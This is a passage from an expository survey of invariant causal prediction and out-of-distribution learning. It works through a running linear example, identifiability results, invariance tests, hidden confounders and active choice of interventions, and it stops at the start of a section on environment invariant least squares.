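# Invariant and environment-specific features in learning from heterogeneous data: when the stable component can be identified

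## The problem and a worked example

Statistical models often learn from data that come from several sources, such as different hospitals, years of a survey, or settings of a laboratory instrument. Some relations in the data hold in every source, while others vary between sources. A model fitted to the mixture will use both kinds if both lower its error, and it may then fail on data from a new source. Researchers in causal inference and out-of-distribution learning (the study of prediction on data that differ from the training data) have worked out conditions under which the stable relations can be identified from the data themselves.

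The usual example comes from image classification. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes photographs in which most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by using the background colour, green or beige, to classify the animals, but it then misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach. Testing the network on held-out photographs does not reveal this fault. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same case with 10,000 pictures from the internet, 70% of them used for training. Background colour also works well on the other 30%, because they come from the same collection.

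A second collection with a different correlation between animal and background helps. In the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, cows stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures in one collection and in 90% in another, taken in a different country. Body shape has the same relation to the label in both collections, but the relation between background and label shifts, which is evidence against relying on the background. The common practice of mixing collections destroys that evidence. They give the example of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled digits from different writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. The shuffling removed the information about what stays the same from writer to writer.

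### Terms

An environment is a source or setting of data with its own probability distribution, and heterogeneity means the differences between these distributions. The model has to predict a target Y from input features X. A feature is invariant if its relation to Y is the same in every environment considered, and environment-specific if that relation changes. Many papers call environment-specific features "spurious" or "variant".

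Whether a relation is invariant depends on which environments are considered. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) distinguishes the environments in the data from the larger set in which the predictor will have to work. The data might cover ten countries when the predictor is meant for all countries, or past stretches of an economic time series when it is meant for future ones. A relation can be constant across the environments in the data but vary across the larger set.

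Most of the theory describes environments with a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one per variable, that says how each variable arises from its direct causes and a noise term:

X_j ← f_j(direct causes of X_j, noise_j)

A variable's parents are its direct causes. Its descendants are all the variables it influences, directly or through others. The models here exclude loops, so no variable is its own descendant. An intervention replaces one variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged. It might hold the variable at a constant, make it respond more strongly to its causes, or change its noise. In these models, different environments are the same system under different interventions.

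The equation for Y is the one equation that must stay the same across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues note that prediction would be impossible if it could change arbitrarily. They do allow the variance of Y's noise to change within a finite range, since that does not change the best prediction rule.

### The running example

The example that the later sections reuse has two inputs and follows a model of Fan and colleagues:

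x₁ = noise of variance 0.5

y = x₁ + noise of variance 0.5

x₂ = s·y + noise of variance 1

All the noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. x₁ is the parent of y, and x₂ is a descendant of y. The value of s differs between environments. The two training environments have s = 1 and s = 2, with equal amounts of data from each. In the photograph example, x₁ corresponds to body shape and x₂ to the background.

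The best predictor from both inputs follows from weighing two pieces of evidence about y by their precision, that is, by one over their variance. Given x₁, the target is centred on x₁ with variance 0.5, hence precision 2. The ratio x₂/s measures y with precision s². The weighted average is

(2·x₁ + s²·(x₂/s)) / (2 + s²) = [2/(2 + s²)]·x₁ + [s/(2 + s²)]·x₂

and its mean squared error is 1/(2 + s²). For s = 1 the coefficients are (2/3, 1/3) and for s = 2 they are (1/3, 1/3). The regression on x₁ alone has coefficient 1 in both environments and error 0.50.

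Pooled training minimises the average error over all the data mixed together; the machine-learning literature calls it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. For a linear predictor a·x₁ + b·x₂, it amounts to solving two equations in the averaged variances and covariances:

0.5·a + 0.75·b = 0.5

0.75·a + 3.5·b = 1.5

The solution is a = 10/19 and b = 6/19, with an average training error of 5/19, about 0.26. That is roughly half the error of x₁ alone, and a held-out test set from the same two environments would confirm the advantage. Now let a third environment arrive with s = −2. The error of any linear predictor in an environment with a given s is

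½(1 − a − b·s)² + ½(1 − b·s)² + b²

which for the pooled predictor comes to 2.04. The constant prediction y = 0 would have had an error of 1.

| Predictor | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Error at s = 1 | Error at s = 2 | Error at s = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 10/19 | 6/19 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.04 |
| Best for s = 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 2.00 |
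| Best for s = 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 2.39 |
| Best for s = −2 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1.50 | 2.39 | 0.17 |

By the error formula, the pooled predictor has lower error than x₁ alone when s is between about 0.51 and 4.16, and higher error outside that interval. The interval is considerably wider than the range of s in the training data, so the pooled predictor remains better under some shifts beyond that range.

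When x₁ is the only input, its coefficient depends only on the equation for y, but when both inputs are used, their coefficients also depend on the equation for x₂, so they contain s and change with it. The economist Trygve Haavelmo drew this distinction in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). In the chapter *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, he calls a relation autonomous to the degree that it survives changes elsewhere in the system, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. A relation derived by combining others is "confluent", and it is never more autonomous than the relations it combines. Haavelmo gives the example of a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road give a relation between the gas pedal and the top speed that is accurate enough for driving, but any change in a working part can make it wrong, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics still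 hold.

### Invariant sets

A set of input variables is invariant if the target Y, given those variables, has the same distribution in every environment. The parents of Y always form an invariant set, provided that no environment changes Y's own equation. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) prove this for linear models in a couple of lines in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Given its parents, Y depends only on its own equation and noise, which are the same in every environment. Bühlmann traces the step from causes to invariance back to Haavelmo and credits Peters and colleagues with the first serious attempt to infer causes from observed invariance.

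The reverse step is harder because several sets can be invariant at once. In the running example, {x₁} is invariant, but so is the empty set, since y has variance 1 whatever the value of s. The set {x₂} is not invariant, because its coefficient is 1/2 in one environment and 2/5 in the other, and neither is the pair {x₁, x₂}. Predicting from the empty set means predicting zero, with an error of 1, so a method must require accuracy as well as invariance to select {x₁}.

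Some invariant sets predict Y more accurately than its parents do. Suppose there is a third input, x₃ = y + noise of variance 1, and this equation is the same in every environment. Then x₃ is an effect of y, yet the predictor (2·x₁ + x₃)/3 is as stable as x₁ and has an error of 0.33 instead of 0.50. According to *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024), a search for the most predictive invariant variables in general arrives at the parents of Y, the children of Y that the interventions leave unaffected, and the other parents of those children. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, call such a set a "stable blanket" and prove that it predicts at least as well as the parents in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues, by contrast, equate the invariant predictor with the one that uses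 only the parents. The two positions are compatible because Arjovsky and colleagues include every intervention on every input among the possible environments, which leaves no child of Y unaffected.

### Why one environment cannot settle the matter

Suppose that only the data with s = 1 exist, in unlimited quantity. Least squares gives the coefficients (2/3, 1/3). Consider a rival account of the same data, in which both inputs cause y:

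x₁ = noise of variance 0.5

x₂ = x₁ + noise of variance 1.5

y = (2/3)·x₁ + (1/3)·x₂ + noise of variance 1/3

The rival model has the same variances and covariances as before, including a variance of 2 for x₂ and 1 for y. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero has no other parameters, so the two models produce data with the same distribution, and no sample size is large enough to tell them apart. Under the rival model, however, x₂ is a cause of y and the invariant predictor is (2/3, 1/3).

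The missing property is identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the environments' distributions determine it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. Fan and colleagues prove a general version of the obstacle in their Proposition 2.2. The true coefficients β* are non-zero only on the invariant set S*. For any other coefficient vector β that puts weight on at least one variable outside S*, there is a distribution in which βᵀx is exactly the conditional mean of y. This distribution satisfies every assumption about the stable relation, provided the bound on the variances is large enough. The best predictor in a single environment can therefore be almost any linear function of x, and its distance from the invariant predictor has no upper limit.

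A second environment distinguishes the two models in the example. If the rival model were right and environments differed only by interventions on the inputs, the coefficients would be (2/3, 1/3) in every environment. The data with s = 2 give (1/3, 1/3), which rules out the rival model under that assumption. The coefficient in the regression on x₁ alone is 1 in both environments.

The second environment must follow a different distribution from the first. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them does not help identify the invariant features. Peters and colleagues point out that if all environments are identical and the data are jointly Gaussian, every subset of the inputs counts as invariant. Splitting a dataset by the value of some variable does create differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can also introduce new misleading correlations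 and destroy the invariance the analyst was looking for. Most of the theory concerns how different the environments must be, and in what respects.

### Best in the worst case

On the training data, x₁ alone has nearly twice the error of the pooled predictor. The argument for using it anyway concerns the worst environment that might turn up. Suppose that an environment with s = 0 is possible. There x₂ is pure noise, and the error formula reduces to

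½(1 − a)² + ½ + b²

which is at least 0.50, with equality only for a = 1 and b = 0. Every other predictor therefore has an error above 0.50 in that environment. The predictor x₁ has an error of exactly 0.50 in every environment, so its worst case is the smallest available. If s can also be arbitrarily large, the comparison becomes lopsided: for any non-zero weight b the error grows roughly as b²s², without limit.

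The general theorems have the same structure. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that regression on an invariant set minimises the largest error over all distributions that share the conditional distribution of Y given that set. Fan and colleagues' Proposition 2.1 covers all distributions with the stable conditional mean, and with the noise variance and the inputs' second moments bounded by σ². Over these distributions, the invariant coefficients β* have a worst-case error of σ², and any other vector β has a worst-case error higher by at least σ²‖β − β*‖². *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) reports a related result by Meinshausen that, for linear models, the causal predictor is the only solution of the worst-case problem if interventions of any strength can act on every variable except Y.

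All of this assumes that the invariance carries over to the new environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that data can test whether a set of features is invariant across the training environments, but not whether it will be invariant in the next one. They doubt that any useful statement about unseen environments is possible without an assumption of this type.

The guarantee also requires that the hostile environments be possible. If s always lies between 1 and 2, the predictor with weights (2/3, 1/3) has an error of at most 0.33 throughout this range. No predictor can do better than 0.33 at s = 1, so this predictor, which uses x₂, is worst-case optimal. Kühne and colleagues give sufficient conditions for the stable blanket to be worst-case optimal. One condition is, roughly, that there is an environment like s = 0 above, where the excluded variables add no information about Y.

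They also construct a case in which the guarantee fails even though the intervention can take any form. The target Y is a fair coin, and environments change how a variable X₂ responds to Y. A second variable X₁ equals Y when X₂ = 0. When X₂ = 1, X₁ equals Y flipped with probability p < 1/2. The stable blanket is empty here, so the invariant predictor always gives probability 1/2 and has a mean squared error of 0.25. But X₁ stays informative however the environment sets X₂, and a classifier that uses it has an error of at most p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for p = 0.1. An environment-specific feature can therefore be safe to use if interventions can do only limited damage to it.

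The invariant predictor is optimal in the worst case, but it can be far from optimal in a particular environment. At s = 1 its error is 0.50, when 0.33 is achievable. At s = −2 it has a much lower error than the pooled predictor, but someone with labelled data from that environment could reach 0.17 by giving x₂ a negative weight.

Averages over environments fall in between. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a model of the same form as the running example, with the coefficient s drawn at random for each environment. If the draws centre on zero, the invariant predictor has the lower expected error on new environments. If they centre on another value, it does so only when the variance of s is large enough. The second case is probably more common in practice, since a misleading feature usually misleads in the same direction, as the pasture does.

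### Forms of invariance

Papers on this subject use "invariance" for several different conditions. Each condition requires one of the following to be the same in every environment, for a set S of inputs or a representation Φ (a function, usually learned, that turns raw inputs into features).

- The whole conditional distribution: P(Y | X_S)
- The conditional mean: E[Y | X_S]
- The best linear fit: the vector β that minimises E[(Y − βᵀX_S)²]
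- The same three conditions with Φ(X) in place of X_S, for example E[Y | Φ(X)]
- The distribution of the features: P(Φ(X))
- The distribution of the features within each class or target value: P(Φ(X) | Y)

Peters and colleagues work with the first condition, which can be written as Y = g(X_S, ε), where neither the function g nor the distribution of the noise ε depends on the environment, and ε is independent of X_S. A constant conditional distribution implies a constant conditional mean, but not the reverse. Suppose the two environments in the running example have s = 2 and s = 1/2 instead. The mean of y given x₂ is then (2/5)·x₂ in both, because s/(s² + 1) takes the same value for s and 1/s, but the variance of y around that mean is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. A method that compares only means would accept x₂ as invariant, while one that compares whole distributions would reject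 it.

The stricter condition can also reject features that should be kept. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The mean of Y given its true cause is the same in both environments, but the distribution is not, so a search for features that give Y a constant conditional distribution discards the cause as well.

If the conditional mean is linear in X_S, as Fan and colleagues' definition requires, a constant conditional mean implies a constant best linear fit. Without linearity the implication can fail, because the best straight line through a curve depends on where the data lie along it. Fan and colleagues note that a constant linear fit is generally the weaker condition, and that the two are equivalent for jointly Gaussian data. As a non-Gaussian example, let x be standard normal and y = x + c·(x² − 1) + noise, with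 a different c in each environment. The best linear fit is y = x in every environment, but the conditional mean curves by a different amount in each.

A single pixel is not a cause of anything on its own, so selecting variables makes no sense when the inputs are pixels. The same conditions can instead apply to a representation Φ(X). Arjovsky and colleagues say that Φ elicits an invariant predictor if a single function w on top of Φ is optimal in every environment. For squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss in classification), this holds exactly when E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment, for every feature value h that occurs in all of them. Setting Φ(x) = x_S recovers the condition for a set of variables S. A later section covers invariant risk minimisation, their training method based on this definition.

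The last two conditions in the list come from domain adaptation, a different tradition in which data are processed to make environments look alike. Neither condition implies a stable relation between features and target, and neither follows from one. In the running example with s fixed at 1, an intervention that raises the variance of x₁ from 0.5 to 2 leaves the relation of y to x₁ unchanged, with coefficient 1. But it changes both P(x₁) and P(x₁ | y), with the expected value of x₁ given y going from 0.5·y to 0.8·y, so the invariant feature fails both conditions. P(x₂ | y) stays the same, although the coefficient for predicting y from x₂ moves from 0.50 to 0.71. Requiring constant P(Φ(X) | Y) would therefore mean keeping x₂ and excluding x₁.

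Requiring P(Φ(X)) to be constant across environments is especially harmful when class frequencies change. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two environments that differ only in that class 1 makes up half of the first and nine tenths of the second. If the features have the same distribution in both, so do the predictions. A classifier that labels the first environment correctly predicts class 1 half of the time in both, so it is wrong on at least 40% of the second. (They report an accuracy of 20% or less, but the constraint alone implies only 60% or less.) Training on the first environment without the constraint would have produced a classifier that worked in both.

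Conditioning on Y instead is meant for problems in which the target produces the inputs. *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) observes that P(Y | X) can be expected to stay constant across environments when X causes Y, but that in many practical problems Y causes X, and differences such as camera viewpoint change how each class appears. If the class frequencies P(Y) are also the same in every environment, constant P(Φ(X) | Y) is the strongest of the conditions on representations, because by Bayes' rule it implies both constant P(Y | Φ(X)) and constant P(Φ(X)). When class frequencies differ, it no longer guarantees either.

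*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) concludes that the choice of condition should follow the causal graph of the problem. When Y causes X, the appropriate condition is a constant P(Φ(X) | Y), and enforcing a condition that belongs to a different graph can make a model depend more on the misleading factors. Even the condition that fits the graph may be too strict. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) models images as pictures of particular objects and shows that the causal features need not satisfy either of the distribution-matching conditions, because environments can contain different objects within the same class. If the cows in two countries are mostly of different breeds, the distribution of body shapes among cows differs between the countries, though shape identifies a cow equally well in both. Arjovsky and colleagues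 prove a stronger result for discrete inputs with noisy binary labels. If only the distribution of X changes between environments, requiring a constant P(Φ(X) | Y) almost surely excludes every non-trivial representation, including the unprocessed input, even though the input's relation to Y is the same in every environment.

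## Which interventions reveal the causes of the target

Peters and colleagues turned the invariance of the parents into a method for finding them, invariant causal prediction (ICP). The data come sorted by environment, and the analyst chooses an acceptable error probability α, often 5%. The method has three steps:

1. Test every subset of the inputs, including the empty set, for invariance.
2. Keep each set that the test does not reject at level α.
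3. Report the variables that belong to all the kept sets.

For linear models, Peters and colleagues propose two tests. The first fits a regression to all environments but one and uses an F-test to check whether its errors in the remaining environment are larger than sampling noise would produce. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments. In the running example, the pooled regression on both inputs has an error of 0.35 at s = 1 and 0.18 at s = 2, so with enough data the second test rejects {x₁, x₂}.

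The analyst does not need to know which variables the environments disturb, as long as no environment changes the equation for Y. An environment can even be a subset of one dataset, provided the variable used to split the data is not a descendant of Y. Peters and colleagues split records of American pupils by distance to the nearest four-year college, which precedes the outcome, a college degree. Splitting the running example by x₂ would break this rule because x₂ is a descendant of Y, and among cases with a high x₂, Y tends to be high for any given x₁.

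### Why the output contains no false cause

Let S* be the set of parents. If the test keeps S*, the output, which is the intersection of all kept sets, is a subset of S*, whichever other sets the test keeps. A valid test rejects S* with probability at most α, so the output contains only parents with probability at least 1 − α. With p inputs there are 2^p tests, but the guarantee depends only on the test of S*, so the method needs no correction for multiple testing.

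The same argument gives confidence intervals for the coefficients. For each variable, the method takes the union of the intervals for its coefficient over all kept sets, using the value 0 for sets that leave the variable out. These unions cover the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

Peters and colleagues measured error rates on simulated data from 100 random settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. ICP's rate of false selections stayed within 5%, while every competing method reached 40% or more in some settings. ICP was best at recovering the exact set of parents in 23 settings, while LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54.

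The guarantee comes with reduced statistical power. An empty output satisfies it trivially, and with only one environment the output is always empty because the empty set always passes the invariance test. Adding environments can enlarge but never shrink the set identifiable with unlimited data.

### ICP on the running example

The table shows the results the tests would give with unlimited data. The first environment always has s = 1 and a variance of 0.5 for x₁. The columns differ in what is changed in the second environment.

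| Set | s rises to 2 | s rises to 2, variance of x₁ to 2 | Variance of x₁ rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | passes: y has variance 1 in both | fails: variance 1, then 2.5 | fails: variance 1, then 2.5 |
| {x₁} | passes: coefficient 1 | passes: coefficient 1 | passes: coefficient 1 |
| {x₂} | fails: 1/2, then 2/5 | fails: 1/2, then 5/11 | fails: 1/2, then 5/7 |
| {x₁, x₂} | fails: (2/3, 1/3), then (1/3, 1/3) | fails: (2/3, 1/3), then (1/3, 1/3) | passes: (2/3, 1/3) in both |
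| Output | nothing | {x₁} | {x₁} |

The first column shows the example from the previous section. ICP returns no variables there, because the two sets that pass have none in common. The interval for the coefficient of x₁ contains both 0 and 1. The data rule out x₂ as a cause but do not determine whether x₁ is one, because the distribution of x₁ did not change between environments. If the second environment also raises the variance of x₁, the variance of y rises too, so the empty set fails and ICP returns {x₁}.

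### Interventions that are sufficient

Theorem 2 of Peters and colleagues gives three conditions, each sufficient to identify all parents of the target in a linear Gaussian model with no hidden variables. In all three, one environment is the undisturbed system.

- Each input other than Y has an environment in which it alone is held at a constant different from its usual mean.
- Each input has an environment in which its noise alone changes, through a shift or a rescaling that alters its variance.
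- A single further environment disturbs the noise of all inputs at once, by independent random factors or shifts with continuous distributions. The coefficients between the inputs may change as well.

The proof for single interventions is by contradiction. If a set lacks a parent and still passes, the residual of its regression must contain some inputs with non-zero weight. At least one of these inputs does not influence any of the others. Intervening on that input alone changes its term in the residual and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the residual's distribution changes and the set fails.

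The first two conditions need as many interventions as inputs, while the third needs only two environments in total. *Doubly Robust Identification of Treatment Effects from Multiple Environments* (De Bartolomeis, Kostin and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast for its method, which needs a similar kind of heterogeneity.

An intervention can fail to reveal a cause by coincidence. Peters and colleagues construct a case with y = x₂ + x₃ + noise and x₃ = −x₂ + noise, in which the noise terms of x₂ and x₃ have the same distribution. Holding either x₂ or x₃ at its mean of zero leaves the distribution of y unchanged, so the empty set passes the invariance test across all three environments. Such cases require coefficients that cancel exactly, and most of the theory excludes them by assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it.

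The conditions of Theorem 2 are sufficient, but much weaker conditions can be enough. Suppose u has variance 1, v = u + noise of variance 1, and y = u + v + noise. Let the second environment raise the noise variance of v to 3. The coefficient in the regression on v alone then falls from 1.5 to 1.25, the residual variance in the regression on u alone rises, and the variance of y changes. Only {u, v} passes, so this one intervention reveals both parents. If the second environment instead raises the variance of u, the regression on u alone is y = 2u + noise in both environments. Then {u} also passes, and the output is only {u}.

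In the favourable case, covered by Peters and colleagues' Theorem 3, a single intervention on the youngest parent of Y identifies all parents if every other parent has an arrow into it and the coefficients are generic. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) later gave the exact rule. Given unlimited data, no hidden variables and faithfulness, ICP returns a parent of Y if and only if the environments act directly on that parent or on one of its children that is an ancestor of Y.

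An intervention further upstream is not enough. In the running example, suppose x₁ = x₀ + noise, where x₀ and the noise each have variance 0.25, and the second environment raises the variance of x₀ to 1.75. The variance of x₁ rises to 2, as in the table. However, {x₀} passes the invariance test along with {x₁}, because y given x₀ has coefficient 1 and residual variance 0.75 in both environments. The two sets do not overlap, so ICP returns the empty set.

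For such cases, Mogensen and colleagues propose taking the union of the minimal invariant sets, those from which no variable can be removed without losing invariance. The union contains only ancestors of Y, and it is itself invariant if no environment acts on Y directly. In this example, the union is {x₀, x₁}. The guarantee needs a stronger assumption than ICP's, because the test must also have the power to reject sets that are not invariant. The union does not help in the first column of the table, where the empty set is the only minimal invariant set.

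### Two conditions on the environments

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, separates two requirements that other papers often combine under the phrase "sufficiently diverse". Both concern the distribution of Y given a set S:

- Descendant activation: for every S that contains a descendant of Y, this distribution differs between some two environments.
- Parent activation: for every S that lacks a parent of Y, this distribution differs between some two environments.

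The original running example meets the first requirement but violates the second, since the empty set passes without containing x₁. The last column of the table meets the second requirement but violates the first, since x₂ is a descendant whose equation never changes, and {x₁, x₂} passes. Only the middle column meets both requirements.

By Patel's Theorem 10, if both hold and no environment changes the equation for Y, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all parents of Y and no descendant of Y. The parents are therefore the unique minimal invariant set and the intersection of all invariant sets. There are usually other invariant sets, because an input that is neither a parent nor a descendant carries no further information about Y once the parents are known, so adding it keeps the set invariant. With m such inputs, there are 2^m invariant sets.

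Parent activation alone is enough for minimality, although Patel derives it from the two conditions together. If every invariant set contains all the parents, and the set of parents is invariant, then it is the smallest invariant set, whether or not adding descendants preserves invariance. The last column shows this, since ICP returns {x₁} there too.

Descendant activation matters more for prediction than parent activation does. If it holds, no invariant set contains a descendant, and no set without descendants predicts Y better than the parents do. Choosing the most accurate invariant set therefore gives the parents' predictor even when parent activation fails. In the first column, this rule picks {x₁} over the empty set. In the last column, it picks {x₁, x₂}, whose error is 0.33 in training but 2.00 in a new environment with s = −2. Environment invariant least squares, which the next section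 covers, also combines accuracy with invariance.

Patel gives simpler conditions that should guarantee the two requirements. For descendants, it is enough that some environment intervenes on a mechanism along a path from Y to each of them. For parents, some environment should shift each parent's distribution given the other parents, and the shift must not cancel out. The second condition must be read strictly, because in the example with x₀ the distribution of the only parent shifts, yet {x₀} is invariant. The shift there comes entirely from an observed variable further upstream.

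Cancellation can also occur in ordinary models. If Y responds to its parents through a curve that flattens out, a large shift in one parent can move Y onto the flat part, where changes in the other parents no longer affect it.

Patel tested the theorem's predictions in simulations of eight random models, each with eight inputs, three of them parents. At a sample size of 1,000, every prediction held each time, including the prediction that sets larger than the parent set pass. In an experiment with 1,000 inputs, Patel removed the shifts in the parents. The average overlap between ICP's output and the true parents, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.41 to 0.03, mostly because the output was nearly empty.

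### False alarms in the invariance tests

ICP's guarantee assumes a test that rejects the true parents with probability at most α. The classical F-test does this for linear Gaussian models. Patel found that such a test is hard to find without these assumptions, after comparing five tests on simulated data with ten inputs, five environments and a sample size of 2,000. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs in which a test rejected the true parents, and it should be 0.05. The three rates are for three forms of the equation for Y: linear, nonlinear but always increasing, and flattening out.

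| Test | False-alarm rates | Rejects sets lacking a parent | Rejects parents plus a descendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares residuals among cases with similar predictions | 0.493, 0.500, 0.240 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000, 1.000, 0.973 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flexible regression, all cases together | 0.060, 0.020, 0.160 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Flexible regression, cases grouped by inputs, with local adjustment | 0.040, 0.060, 0.080 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
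| Flexible regression, cases grouped by inputs (Patel's choice) | 0.067, 0.060, 0.087 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Large differences between environments make invariance informative, but they also make some tests of it unreliable. Interventions move the inputs, so different environments occupy different regions of input space. Any error in the fitted regression then varies from region to region, and a test can falsely indicate a change in the relation between inputs and target. The generalised covariance measure, an established test of conditional independence, also requires predicting the environment from the inputs, and it breaks down when strong interventions make the environment almost certain given the inputs.

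Patel's chosen test comes close to the nominal rate of 0.05. Each figure is based on 150 runs, so the sampling error is about 0.02. This makes 0.067 and 0.060 compatible with the nominal rate, while 0.087 is about two standard errors above it. But the test detects an added descendant only 28% of the time. Missing descendants does little harm to a search that stops at the smallest set that passes, but it does considerably more harm to one that looks for the most accurate set.

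Remaining errors in the test carry over to the output. In the experiment with 1,000 inputs and a sample size of 1,000, the intersection of the kept sets contained an average of 0.38 false causes per run. The false causes appeared in runs where the test had rejected the set of true parents, so the intersection could include other variables.

### When a stable relation is not causal

The simplest case is the undisturbed descendant, x₂, in the last column of the table. ICP leaves x₂ out because {x₁} also passes, so its claim about causes is still correct. A method that reports a single invariant set could wrongly include x₂ among the causes.

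How serious a hidden variable's effect is depends on its position in the causal graph. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, distinguish hidden mediators from hidden common causes. If x influences y only through an unobserved h, the relation between x and y remains invariant as long as no environment disturbs h. The method then reports x as a direct cause when it is an indirect one, which does not affect prediction. In a simulation with eight observed inputs, three hidden variables and two environments, Borriero and colleagues chose the best-fitting set among those that passed, and recovered the correct graph over the observed variables in 92% of 50 runs.

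A hidden common cause breaks the invariance itself. Suppose h has variance 0.25 and is unobserved, and

x₁ = h + noise of variance 0.25

y = x₁ + h + noise of variance 0.5

The true effect of x₁ is 1, but regression gives 1.5 because x₁ also carries information about h. If a second environment raises the noise variance of x₁ to 1.75, the coefficient drops to 1.125. The test then rejects {x₁}, even though x₁ causes y and the equation for y is the same in both environments.

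ICP returns nothing in this case, but in others it can return the wrong variable. Let x₀ influence x₁, let h influence both x₁ and y as before, and let the environments act only on x₀. Now {x₀} and {x₀, x₁} pass while {x₁} fails, so ICP returns x₀, an indirect cause of y. Peters and colleagues describe a case with this pattern and prove that, under faithfulness and with unlimited data, ICP returns only ancestors of y, even when there are hidden common causes.

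A weaker form of invariance still holds. The quantity y − x₁ equals h plus noise, and it has the same distribution in both environments even though it is correlated with x₁. For any other coefficient γ, the variance of y − γx₁ differs between the environments. We can therefore recover the true effect by finding the coefficients that keep the residual's distribution constant. Peters and colleagues prove this for environments that add independent noise to all inputs. Least squares cannot find these coefficients, and a brute-force search takes time exponential in the number of inputs. Borriero and colleagues rely on the same weak invariance and add instrumental variables, which affect the inputs and affect Y only through them.

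Another shortcut uses differences between covariances. In the example, the covariance of x₁ and y rises from 0.75 to 2.25, and the variance of x₁ rises from 0.5 to 2. Because h contributes the same amount in both environments, its contribution cancels in the subtraction. Dividing the increase in covariance by the increase in variance gives 1.5/1.5 = 1, the true effect. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes backShift, a 2015 method that applies this idea to whole linear systems. It requires that the environments only add shifts to the variables and that these shifts vary enough between environments.

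When the target's own equation changes across environments, the method usually identifies no causes. Even a change in the variance of Y's noise makes a test of the whole distribution reject the true parents, as in the earlier example from Arjovsky and colleagues. Peters and colleagues show that under faithfulness every other set fails too, so the output is empty. The output is also empty when the empty set passes the test, which means the environments did not disturb anything upstream of Y. If instead every set failed, an assumption is wrong, perhaps because of a hidden common cause or an intervention on Y.

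When only a few environments are likely to have changed the target's equation, Peters and colleagues suggest loosening the rule to keep any set that is invariant across all but at most V environments, whichever those are. The guarantee then holds with up to V such changes, but more sets pass and the output shrinks. *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable* (2023) gives an identifiability result for the parents, and a voting procedure to estimate them, when the target itself is intervened on.

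### Choosing the next intervention

An experimenter who can choose what to disturb does not have to intervene on every input. Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, run ICP after each experiment and use the sets that passed to choose the next target. They combine three rules for narrowing the candidates:

- Drop a variable if the empty set still passes after an intervention on it. The variable cannot be upstream of Y.
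- Skip a variable for the current round if it appears in fewer than half of the sets that passed. Adding an ancestor of Y to an invariant set leaves the set invariant, so every ancestor appears in at least half of them.
- Consider only variables with a non-zero coefficient in the regression of Y on all inputs, which include the parents.

The experimenter then picks at random among the remaining candidates. Over T rounds, the experimenter tests at level α/T in each round to keep the overall error probability at most α.

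In the running example, suppose the first experiment changed s, which is an intervention on x₂, and the empty set and {x₁} passed. The first rule drops x₂, and the second also drops it because it appears in neither set. The variable x₁ appears in exactly half of the sets, so it remains a candidate. The next intervention is therefore on x₁, after which ICP returns {x₁}.

In simulations on 1,000 random models with unlimited data, combining the second and third rules required the fewest interventions on average. The ranking changed with finite samples. The third rule did well at first but then stopped improving, because its estimate of the relevant variables sometimes missed a parent and the search never reconsidered that variable. The first rule worked well across sample sizes. Choosing targets entirely at random was slower at the start but was the most robust strategy when the number of experiments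 was unlimited.

Gamella and Heinze-Deml also compared their method with ABCD, a Bayesian method for choosing experiments. ABCD recovered more parents in the first few rounds but also returned false ones, and it did not reach full recovery in 50 rounds. Gamella and Heinze-Deml's method often returned nothing at first, but it kept its error guarantee and approached full recovery.

It is still unclear which intervention is best. Gamella and Heinze-Deml treat any direct intervention on a parent as maximally informative. But under the exact rule of Mogensen and colleagues, an intervention on one parent can also reveal other parents that influence it, as in the example with u and v. None of the three rules uses this fact.

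In *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning*, Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023) give an algorithm for the simpler problem in which Y has one parent. The algorithm finds the parent by intervening on one variable at a time, and they derive the exact expected number of interventions. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of variables for some kinds of graph, and more slowly than linearly under more general assumptions. They prove that no algorithm restricted to single-variable interventions can do better, and they extend the algorithm to targets with several parents.

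## How much the misleading relations must vary

In the running example, invariant causal prediction selects no variables because the empty set is as invariant as {x₁}. Environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), a method by Fan and colleagues, avoids this outcome by scoring accuracy and invariance together. Its theory also quantifies how much the relation between x₂ and y must change before the data can show that the relation is misleading.

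### The objective

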